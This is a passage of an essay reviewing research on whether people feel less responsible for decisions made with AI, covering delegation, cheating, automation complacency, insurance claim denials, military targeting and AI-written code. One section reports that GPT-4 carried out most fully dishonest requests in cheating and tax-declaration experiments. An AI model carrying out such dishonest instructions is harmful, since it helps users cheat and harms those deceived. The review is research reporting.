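Two more studies support the second half of that pattern. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers held people slightly more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following the same kind of advice from a human. For generous choices the difference was only about 2.6 points, and observers did not punish people any less for following a human. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how humans and AI influence moral decisions. In interviews, a participant who had faced human opinions described tension and perhaps a fear of judgement. People who had read an AI's reasoning described it as a guide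 to the right answer, and did not feel they had given up their agency by following it. Pressure from other people may feel more like a loss of control than advice from a machine does, even when both change the decision.

Whether AI makes the claims reviewer feel less responsible may therefore depend on what it replaced. A reviewer who used to decide every claim alone will probably feel less responsible after the insurer installs the software. If the software replaced a second reviewer, the remaining reviewer might feel about as responsible as before, or even more so. This supports part of Khomkhunsorn's argument, because AI can weaken people's sense of responsibility for their decisions. But the loss may come mostly from sharing a decision, which people in large organisations did long before AI.

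It also matters whether people imagined the task or performed it. In all the studies where people took a larger share of the responsibility with an AI, they only imagined the task and knew nothing about what each teammate had done. People who performed a task could see how much they had contributed. I expect real reviewers to be closer to those who performed a task, since they know whether they opened the file.

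Several comparisons are still missing from this group of studies:

- Nobody has judged their own wrongdoing after getting the same approval from an AI and from a human adviser.
- In the imagined cases, nobody judged their own decision both with an AI and without any partner.
- Kirchkamp and Strobel used all three baselines, but the worst possible result was that a stranger lost €8. Nobody has done the same with a decision that could seriously harm someone.
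- Nobody has held people's real influence constant while changing only how authoritative or reliable the AI seemed. This would be the best test of Khomkhunsorn's view against the view that people are simply judging their influence correctly.

None of the studies followed professionals through months of working with an AI, either.

### Signing text that feels like someone else's

Research on AI-written text is closer to the case of the reviewer's signature, because it separates putting one's name to a text from feeling that the text is one's own. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and upload them to a website. Each person wrote one postcard unaided, edited one that GPT-3 had written, chose one from three by GPT-3, and accepted one by GPT-3 without changes. They then rated whether each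 text should belong to them or to the AI.

Participants felt much less ownership of all three kinds of AI postcard than of the one they had written. Yet when they filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each kind, and most of the rest named themselves. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

How often people credit the AI depends heavily on the form they fill in. In a second study, 96 people received AI-written postcards and chose the author from a list that included the AI. This time 74% credited it. Participants also received a postcard that they were told a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written, though it was AI-written too. They felt slightly more ownership when they thought an AI had written the text than when they thought Sasha had. Together, the two studies show the same pattern as the experiments on responsibility. People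 feel the most ownership when they work alone, and no less with an AI than with another person.

Later work has found a similar loss of ownership in programming. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 59 computing students three short tasks and analysed the results of 55. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could search the web without AI. The ChatGPT group scored higher (89% against 69%) but considered only 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% in the other group.

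Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others. This matters for accountability because students who do not remember their code may be unable to explain why it fails, however willing they are. But Bergh and Vassar do not show that feeling less ownership caused the poorer recall. Students who let ChatGPT write the code had less reason to feel that it was theirs and also less opportunity to learn it.

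People also seem to feel more ownership of a text when they contribute more to it. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), earlier research found that writers' sense of ownership fell more when an AI suggested whole paragraphs than when it suggested sentences. Writing longer prompts can restore some of that feeling, though *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes this as only a partial remedy. Like the self-ratings in Douer and Meyer's experiments, these results suggest that people notice how much of the work they did.

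Feeling ownership of a text differs from feeling responsible for it. Draxler and colleagues asked whom a postcard should belong to, a question closer to who gets credit than to who answers for a mistake. A press officer may feel no ownership of a statement that a colleague drafted and still feel entirely responsible for an error in it. The studies show that people readily sign work that does not feel like theirs, but no participant had to face someone harmed by the work.

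### Guilt among drone crews

Drone crews face serious harm, and many feel it strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of the moral buffer, since Cummings expected a screen to distance people from what they do, and Coeckelbergh expected fighting through a display to make killing feel less serious.

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer, spent a year studying drone pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74% of the pilots he interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first air strike, and the figure was much the same whether or not they had been deployed in combat before. All of them said the job was not like a game. However, an emotional reaction could include excitement or relief, not just guilt.

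More direct evidence comes from research on moral injury, the distress people suffer when they violate their own deeply held moral beliefs. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields and their impact* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Chinese military hospitals, reports that drone crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame, and dwell on their missions more, than crews who only carry out surveillance. Both groups watch distressing events remotely, on a screen, so the difference suggests that people's feelings depend on what they did as well as on what they saw, although the two jobs may also attract different people.

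Rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) are harder to interpret. A large study that Xue and colleagues cite found PTSD in 8.2% of US Army drone operators within two years, compared with typical rates of 10–18% among deployed combat troops. Distance may have protected the operators, but some may have hidden their symptoms, and others may not have qualified for the diagnosis because their own lives were never in danger. PTSD is also a poor measure of how responsible people feel, since someone can develop it after an attack in which they did nothing wrong.

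The evidence from these crews is more about distance than about AI. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent still positions the aircraft and releases the weapon, whereas the claims reviewer approves a recommendation. The crews' guilt shows that a screen does not always create a moral buffer, but not whether they would feel the same guilt if software also chose the target.

The drone crew and the claims reviewer also see very different things on their screens. *The Distance Paradox*, an article on Reaper drone crews, describes how they can become visually intimate with the people they watch, who come to seem human again despite the distance. A crew may see a target's daily life before a strike and the damage afterwards, while the claims reviewer sees only a short summary.

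## Whether feeling less responsible changes what people do

People tend to feel less responsible for a decision they make with an AI than for one they make alone. This matters to patients mainly if it changes what people do. A claims reviewer who regards denials as the system's decisions might open fewer files, or just as many as before. Khomkhunsorn worries about this weaker sense of responsibility largely because he expects it to lead to worse conduct.

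For him to be right, working with AI must make people feel less responsible, and feeling less responsible must itself change how they act. The second is harder to show. Suppose reviewers opened one file in ten before the insurer installed its software and now open one in fifty. They may have stopped regarding the denials as their own. But they may also trust the system because it is usually right, have more claims to get through, or find clicking easier than reading. Any of these other causes could produce the same drop even if reviewers felt as responsible as ever, and appealing to their sense of responsibility would then do little good.

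The best test would change how responsible people feel while keeping the machine's accuracy, the workload and the effort of checking the same. Researchers could adapt the drone-strike simulation in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants judged whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians, received feedback from an AI, and could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile. The feedback was in fact random. In the new version, researchers could tell half the participants that they alone would answer for each strike, ask everyone how responsible they felt before firing, and compare how often the two groups followed the AI.

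Most existing studies change the machine and record what people do, without separately changing how responsible people feel. Researchers also can't assume that people feel less responsible when they work with a machine. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people who imagined working in a bank gave themselves a larger share of the responsibility with an AI teammate.

### Control and caution in a balloon game

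Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested both links, though for the sense of agency rather than felt responsibility. Students inflated a balloon on a screen and earned a little more with each pump, but earned nothing if the balloon burst. Stopping later was therefore riskier. In the first experiment, 55 students either pumped by hand or let a computer pump until they pressed a key to stop it. Among the balloons that did not burst, students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer.

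In the next experiment, the computer did all the pumping, and 43 students had varying amounts of choice over how it started. At one extreme they could press any key whenever they liked, and at the other the pumping started by itself. After each balloon, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over it. The average rating fell from 5.1 with the most choice to 3.8 with the least. Students also took slightly less risk when the pumping started by itself (20.5 pumps) than when they chose the moment but the computer chose the key (21.7 pumps).

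Chen and Zhang then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. In their analysis, the sense of agency accounted for the whole effect of automation on risk-taking. But students gave their ratings after each balloon, when they already knew the outcome. The analysis included only balloons that had not burst, so more pumps always meant more money, and students may have felt more in control because they had just won more. A mediation analysis can't establish whether the sense of agency affected risk-taking or the other way round.

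A third experiment, with 51 students, suggests that other causes can matter more. A warning sometimes flashed when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. Students took more risk when warnings were more reliable, stopping after an average of 37.4 pumps when warnings appeared for 80% of balloons and 32.5 when they appeared for 20%. Students also felt more in control when warnings were more reliable, but Chen and Zhang estimate that this accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on risk-taking. Students who saw a warning could work out roughly how much further they could safely go.

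The results also do not fit well with Khomkhunsorn's fear that people who feel less ownership will take less care, since students who felt less in control were more cautious. The game may be a poor guide to his case, though, because the students were risking their own money and nobody else could lose anything.

### Cheating through a machine

Dishonesty is a better test, because people who cheat know they are doing wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six after seeing a two earned four extra cents.

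In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
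| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues assigned people to these conditions at random, so the difference in conduct is not just due to different kinds of people choosing each method. In a second experiment, 801 people could decide whether to use the machine, and the rates among those who used it were very similar.

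Part of the gap may come from how the choice was set up. The dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But many more people turned it all the way to profit than chance would predict. Köbis and colleagues also found the same pattern when they compared the reported die rolls instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

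The researchers explain the results through what they call moral cost. People often pass up a chance to cheat because they do not want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who sets a dial to profit can get the money without telling the machine to lie. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, called this a "convenient moral distance" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

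The experiments do not show that participants felt less responsible, although this sounds much like a case of it. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about their moral emotions but found no clear interpretation of the answers. People may have set the dial to profit while feeling fully responsible, because they expected that nobody could prove what they meant by it. The dial would then have made cheating easier to deny to others without changing how people saw themselves.

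Two other results don't fit the explanation well. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would hand over the task when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so whichever method they were offered. They also did not expect honesty to fall to 75% among people who had to spell out every false report. A more ordinary explanation for that drop is that someone who writes a rule decides to cheat only once, whereas someone who reports ten rolls has to lie each time.

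It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to machines. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent, and did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. In another experiment, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They wanted an AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a statistically reliable but small difference.

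Human and machine agents differed far more. GPT-4, now an old model, carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. In the tax task, the figures were 61% and 26%. Delegating to machines could therefore increase cheating even if the people giving the instructions felt as responsible as before, because they would no longer have a human assistant who might refuse.

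### Paying to involve ChatGPT

People might also use a machine because it saves them trouble. In the economic games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could let a language model decide for them, and those who did were not asked to write a justification. Participants delegated at least 20% of decisions in every situation, and more than half of decisions about whether to trust another player. They may have done so to avoid blame for a selfish choice or just to avoid writing the justification.

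Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) reversed this incentive in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* by making the AI inconvenient to use. Participants had $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% used ChatGPT anyway, and they gave the stranger significantly less money.

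Participants chose for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial people, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve it than selfish people. This fits their interpretation that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. They also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of distance from the stranger.

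Tontrup and Sprigman also found that people were more likely to use ChatGPT if they thought it bore more of the responsibility for the payment. This is the closest that these experiments on real selfish choices come to linking responsibility with behavior. But people can attribute responsibility to the AI without feeling less responsible themselves, and someone who has decided to keep most of the money has a reason to say that the AI shares the responsibility. Randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT would show whether its involvement makes them give less, or whether people who already intend to give less seek it out to share the responsibility.

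Guilt has a clearer statistical link to what people say they would do. In three experiments, *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* asked participants to imagine noticing a billing error at a shop checkout. They were less willing to report it to an AI than to a human cashier, partly because they expected to feel less guilty about staying silent. One experiment also ruled out empathy and the chance of getting caught as explanations. But participants only said what they intended to do, and the AI was the cashier they would be deceiving. When a reviewer denies a claim with an AI's help, the AI is a partner in the decision and the person harmed is a human patient.

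### Trusting an AI in order to use it

Trust and felt responsibility may also be hard to separate because people can persuade themselves that a machine is competent when they want to hand it a difficult choice. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this with 5,639 people at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Participants faced a choice between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could decide themselves or delegate the decision to either an AI or another participant, depending on their group.

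In the first study, 17% of participants delegated the decision when they could delegate to an AI, and about 7% did when they could delegate to a human. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Many people say in surveys that they do not want machines to make moral decisions, but some may change their minds when they have to decide themselves.

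Hüholt and Szech reasoned that if people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do so more often when a choice has real consequences. Delegation to the AI did rise, from 26% when the donation was hypothetical to 30% when it was real, but delegation to a human unexpectedly fell from 21% to 16%.

Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Among those who could delegate only to a human, the AI's average rating was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjust their beliefs about an AI to justify handing it a choice they would rather avoid. If so, trust and the wish to shed responsibility are not always rival explanations for delegating, because the wish may produce some of the trust.

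The reasons people gave can support either view. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people delegate to an AI because they trust it and to a person because they want to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech would say that "the AI will decide better" is a convenient excuse. Fewer than 100 people delegated in that study, so the percentages are rough.

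In the second study, people who delegated also reported less responsibility, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was somewhat larger for those who delegated to the AI. The score averaged how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how strong a moral duty they felt. But they answered after delegating, when they did have less to do with the outcome, so feeling less responsible may have been a result of delegating rather than its cause. Delegating was also hardly misconduct, since both donations went to effective charities.

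### Looking without seeing

Many of the harms that worry critics of automation come from people checking too little rather than cheating. Cummings suspected that social loafing, which psychologists had studied in groups of people, might also occur when people work with computers. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people put less effort into a task they shared with a robot.

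Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, which let the computer record how much of each board they examined and for how long. One group worked alone. The other checked boards that a robot called Panda appeared to have inspected already, with red marks around the defects it had found. Panda marked every defect in the first three of four blocks but missed five in the last.

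Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for students working with Panda. Yet both groups examined about 90% of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it. Both said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task, and none of these ratings differed significantly between the groups.

Cymek and colleagues think that the students with Panda kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, the robot affected how well people checked without making them feel less responsible. The students had probably come to expect no mistakes because the robot had made none in three blocks. This is a reason to doubt that feeling responsible is enough to make people check well.

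This one study had only about 20 students in each group, though, and measured felt responsibility with a single question at the end, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The difference in defects found is also less certain than it looks. Going by the reported test statistic, it reaches the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test of whether the group with the robot did worse, as Cymek and colleagues had predicted.

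Other experiments show that less effort does not always lead to worse results. Cymek and colleagues describe one in which people filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They tended to report the least effort with the robot but filled just as many bags. In another, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more faults than people who checked alone. An employer who replaces the first checker with an AI may therefore be keeping a problem that already existed when both checkers were human.

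### Drivers who should take back control

Khomkhunsorn's idea of active responsibility includes a readiness to step in, which a driver needs when a self-driving system reaches its limits. Ryad Titah of HEC Montréal and his colleagues studied what influences a driver's decision to take back control. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, they report that drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. The drivers' sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

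The article's suggestion that automation may encourage many users "to shun responsibility to intervene" goes further than the finding. The drivers said overall that they accepted responsibility when using such a car, and trust was the factor that mattered. A driver can fully accept responsibility for the car and still look away because it has never made a mistake. The result also concerns intentions, and a driver who intends to take over may not notice in time that they need to.

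A doctoral thesis that Titah co-supervised found a very weak link between agency and behaviour. Tkiouat (2024), in *The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation*, surveyed 1,665 drivers in Quebec whose cars could keep their lane and adjust their speed. Drivers with a stronger sense of agency were slightly less likely to say that they used the automation when they were not alert. The strength of this link was −0.10, where 0 means no relationship. Doing other things at the wheel, such as reading or using a phone, was more strongly linked to using the automation when not alert, at 0.33.

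Trust was only weakly related to using the automation when not alert (0.12), but strongly related to using it in conditions near its limits (0.45). Drivers who trusted the system more also thought they were more aware of their surroundings, the opposite of what Tkiouat had expected. He suggests they overestimated their awareness, perhaps because they believed they needed less of it. Drivers answered the survey only once, so it cannot show what caused what. A driver who likes taking risks might use a phone at the wheel and rely on automation in bad weather without either habit causing the other.

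In a driving-simulator experiment from the same thesis, Tkiouat found that people's learned expectations also matter. Some drivers repeatedly had to watch the road for long periods without doing anything. Others watched for shorter periods and then had to take over. When all the drivers later received a request to take over, those who were used to doing so responded faster. The length of the watching and what followed it both differed between the groups, so their effects can't be separated, but either could affect a driver's readiness without changing how responsible they feel.

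### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

In real institutions, the stakes are higher and people have longer experience, but there is less information about what they feel. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked claims against a list Cigna had drawn up and flagged those in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could sign 50 in ten seconds.

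Cigna said the reporting was misleading. It said the software is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and speeds up payments for routine tests. It also said that nobody goes without care because of the reviews, since they happen after treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit against the company over the system go ahead.

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not examine each case, but it isn't evidence of how they felt about that. Some may have thought the software had made the decision. Others may have felt responsible for every denial but believed the list was medically sound, or felt uneasy and signed because it was their job. The company also designed the process so that one doctor could sign many denials at once, and a doctor who wanted to read every file would have been working against that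 process.

In another case, the pressure to follow the machine was explicit. NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1%, and that staff who missed the target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not determine coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let part of a lawsuit over the tool proceed.

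An employee under such a target might follow the algorithm closely because they no longer cared about the patient, or because they cared but feared dismissal, and their records would look the same either way. If the employer dropped the target and staff began to depart from the predictions, that would suggest the target had been stopping them. If they kept following the predictions, trust, habit or a lost sense of responsibility would become more likely explanations.

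### Polish caseworkers who rarely disagreed

Poland introduced a profiling system for unemployed people in 2014. A computer placed each person in one of three categories based on their personal details and answers to interview questions, and the category determined what help they could get. Caseworkers at job centres could change the category, and the government presented their judgement as a safeguard. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, caseworkers changed the category in only 0.58% of cases.

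A low rate of disagreement does not by itself prove neglect. If the system had been right 99.4% of the time, careful caseworkers would have overruled it in about 0.6% of cases. But the three categories were crude, and Panoptykon's researchers found other reasons for following them. Caseworkers had little time, some feared trouble with their superiors if they changed a result, and some believed the computer was more objective than they were. Caseworkers could have acted on any of these reasons without feeling less responsible for their clients.

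Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the profiling system, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had introduced part of it without a proper basis in statute. The government abolished the system in 2019. This removed the source of the bad decisions without anyone having to establish how caseworkers felt about them.

### Officers who approved targets in 20 seconds

The strongest testimony about feeling responsible comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked tens of thousands of Palestinian men as suspected militants for possible assassination. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man, and added nothing as a human beyond a stamp of approval. According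 to the officers, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is legitimate under international law.

These accounts include some evidence of what people experienced, which the override rates and signing times do not. One officer said that he and his colleagues had all lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and said of Lavender: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer. It suggests that, at least for him, the machine changed how it felt to approve a killing.

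It does not show that he would have acted differently without that change. The officers also described superiors who kept demanding more targets, and a decision early in the war to rely on the system after a sample check suggested it was 90% accurate. Anger, pressure from superiors and trust in the system all made it easier to approve targets, as did the machine's coldness. An officer who felt responsible for every death might have refused to take part, and that would have mattered. But if he had stayed and kept to the same pace, he would still have had only 20 seconds to check each target for mistakes.

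## Whether developers and managers recognise their obligations

Managers and developers, not the claims reviewer, set the pace of 400 claims a day and designed summaries that leave out doctors' letters, probably long before the patient's claim arrived. Active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, therefore falls on them as well as on the reviewer.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who do not see an obligation from people who see it but lack the ability or motivation to meet it. The IT manager in their example sincerely thinks that limiting harm to users is not her job. She may have picked up this belief from her education or the business culture around her. A developer of the claims software could similarly believe that the job is to make summaries short and that the insurer will check whether they are complete.

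A second developer might know that a missing letter could cause a patient to miss her treatment, but have no time to fix the fault or be afraid to delay the release. Telling the first developer about the duty might be enough, but the second already knows about it.

People who lack only the ability to meet their obligations deserve a different judgement from people who lack the motivation. A developer has some excuse if a manager forbids a delay, but none if the developer cannot be bothered to ask for one.

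### Between science, the market and the state

Udo Pesch, who studies the ethics of technology, offered an explanation in 2015 for why engineers might not see their obligations. Engineers' work draws on science, the market and the state, which have different goals, so an engineer may be unsure whether to aim at truth, innovation or market share. According to Pesch, philosophers and statesmen have long reflected on what science, markets and states are for, but have never given technology the same attention. Engineers have no institution of their own for examining the values built into their designs, so they fall back on the routines of their professional networks. He thinks they need forums that prompt them to reflect on their choices.

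This helps to explain how well-meaning people can overlook a duty. But it applies to engineers in general, so it cannot explain why some speak up and others with the same training do not. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project stopped. Those employees recognised an obligation, although *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) calls the case an anomaly.

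### Somebody else's job

Developers often notice possible harms but think someone else should deal with them. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole.

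One engineer had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open-source project. He did not expect anyone to check a demonstration for bias, and he assumed the next engineer would know about the problem. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he believed, not making excuses, so he is much like the sincere IT manager.

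Being closer to the users did not always help. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality services for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Another participant did no work on responsible AI because nobody had given him time for it.

Modularity also limits what developers know about a product. According to a summary of the research, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers find it harder to feel responsible when they don't know where the data came from or how customers will use the product. For example, programmers who write a general tool for summarising documents may never learn that an insurer uses it to deny claims.

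Orr and Davis interviewed 21 Australian practitioners, seven each from universities, business and government. The practitioners shifted responsibility away from themselves in several ways. Some looked to the law, and one said that the first question is always whether something is legal. Another trusted the company's ethical standards but could not remember its motto. Others pointed to clients, users or the unpredictability of the machines.

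Clients told practitioners what to build but rarely understood how it worked, so the practitioners made many of the technical decisions alone and accepted responsibility for them. All 21 said ethics was a critical part of their work, but the obligation they recognised was often narrow.

Managers may define their responsibilities just as narrowly. One of the Australians said executives tell data scientists to maximise profit and give them no moral direction. A company can then advertise on a neo-Nazi site because the site brings in clicks, even though nobody at the company wanted to support it. The executives leave the method to the data scientists, who assume the executives have already settled the goal. However, this is a subordinate's account of executives, and neither study provides much evidence of how senior managers see their own duties.

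People can also make a moral decision without noticing that it is one. In 2022 interviews with 40 AI developers from around the world, 17 called their occupation neither ethical nor unethical. Yet interviewees described choosing how much fairness to give up for more safety, sometimes without consulting anyone. Similarly, a 100-word limit on each claim summary affects whether the reviewer learns about the doctor's letter, though it might look like a layout choice.

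### Feeling responsible without the power to act

The 2022 interviews give some support to a competing explanation, that developers do feel responsible but cannot do much about it. Of the 37 developers asked whether they could pause a project or withdraw a component to investigate a possible harm, 17 said they could, 13 said they could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven said they lacked the authority. But many did not want more power. When asked what developers ought to be able to do, 18 thought that raising the matter was enough, and 16 thought they should be able to act directly. People who agree to discuss ethics are probably more concerned about it than most, so other developers might be even less likely to want the power to act directly.

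Widder and Nafus also met people who cared but had little say. One woman's team was asked to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would count their breaks as idle time. Her team felt they had to prevent this quietly, so they kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

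Even people who speak openly may not be listened to. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) drew on 75 interviews with technologists and activists about whose ethical concerns count as legitimate. Approaches relying on automation and measurement had gained some acceptance, but those based on people's lived experience had not. A developer who can show that a system's error rate differs between groups may therefore be taken more seriously than one who says that the garment workers looked exhausted.

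Interviews alone can't show whether lack of power or failure to see an obligation matters more. A developer who says "I have no authority" may be powerless, or may be indifferent and using a convenient excuse. Lack of power could also cause the failure to see an obligation, if people stop thinking about harms they can do nothing about.

An experiment could separate the two. Suppose a large company has many teams working on tools like the claims software, and some of the tools drop important documents. The company could give a random half of the teams the authority and paid time to delay a release. It could also tell a separately drawn random half that preventing harm to patients is part of their job. Researchers would then count the faults each team reported and fixed.

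If developers acted differently once they had authority and time, they had probably recognised the obligation all along. If they acted differently once they were told about it, they had probably not recognised it before, or had doubted that the company meant it. If neither helped, a lack of motivation or skill would be a more likely explanation. None of these interview studies could make such a comparison, and the 17 developers who said they could pause a project might never have used that power.

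### Code that an agent wrote

Many programmers now do a job like the claims reviewer's. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. The previous autumn the figure was 50%. A programmer who approves such code is both a user of AI and a developer whose product can harm others.

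In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) compared three levels of AI assistance, from minimal help to writing all the code. Each of the 30 participants experienced all three. They felt less responsible when the AI made substantial suggestions or wrote everything than when it helped only a little, and their sense that the code belonged to them fell with each increase in assistance. Yet at every level they were about equally willing to accept accountability for code in a working product.

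These participants felt less ownership but said they would still accept responsibility, which is a problem for Khomkhunsorn, who expects people to stop answering for decisions they do not experience as their own. However, they were saying what they would accept, and no one had been harmed. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, asks whether people would describe their relationship to the code in the same way after a failure, and notes that this needs evidence about what they actually do. In his invented example, a developer glances at AI-written code and approves it, and the resulting crash prevents a student from enrolling. The developer can truthfully say that the AI wrote the faulty line, but that does not settle who should have caught it or who has to get the student enrolled.

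Developers can also accept responsibility for code without reading it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines the writings of four prominent developers, all of whom hold that a human remains responsible for the result. Armin Ronacher judges every line "as if I wrote it myself", and Mitchell Hashimoto tells people never to release AI-written code without a thorough manual review. But another of the four says he doesn't read much code any more. He may have other good ways of checking it, such as automated tests, so this is not necessarily neglect.

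The companies that sell these tools make their customers responsible for checking the work. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that they made users responsible for whether the code is correct, no matter how much of the work the AI did by itself. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared such terms with the tools' documentation. The terms of one tool, Cursor, require users to evaluate its suggestions themselves, but its documentation describes a product that can evaluate code and record its own approval.

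In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record showing whether a user had carried out the required check. An approval shows that someone with authority accepted the code, but not what they understood. This was already true when colleagues reviewed each other's work, though a colleague could answer questions later. Farrag and Saber studied documents, not programmers, so they cannot say how often people skip the check.

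Replacing a human reviewer with an AI may also change why programmers take care. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described a shared duty to their team when colleagues reviewed their code. With an AI reviewer, they relied more on their own professional standards. That may work well for someone like Ronacher, but a programmer with lower standards would lose the pressure from colleagues.

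### When people dispute the obligation

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of the IT manager assumes that she has a duty to limit her products' harm to users. She might reply that privacy law already sets the limits, that customers can choose what to buy, and that going further would impose her own values on them. She may be wrong, but if she has considered the question and reached this answer, she disagrees with her critics about what her obligation is, and it is misleading to call her unaware of it.

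The same problem affects the interviews. One of Widder and Nafus's participants compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to produce gun barrels, and he did not see how he could prevent the harm. It is reasonable to expect him not to supply a customer he knows to be dangerous, but much less reasonable to expect him to foresee every use of a general tool. Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists that assume developers can know about and control the whole system, and would instead base obligations on the working relationships people have or could build.

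The word "gap" fits when people agree that somebody should prevent a harm but nobody does. The missing letters are an example if the developers leave the checking to the insurer and the insurer assumes that the developers have done it. Each side may have a plausible reason for thinking the job belongs to the other, but patients still go without protection. The managers who bought the software can assign the job to someone, so they have an obligation to do that even if it was unclear who should have done the checking.

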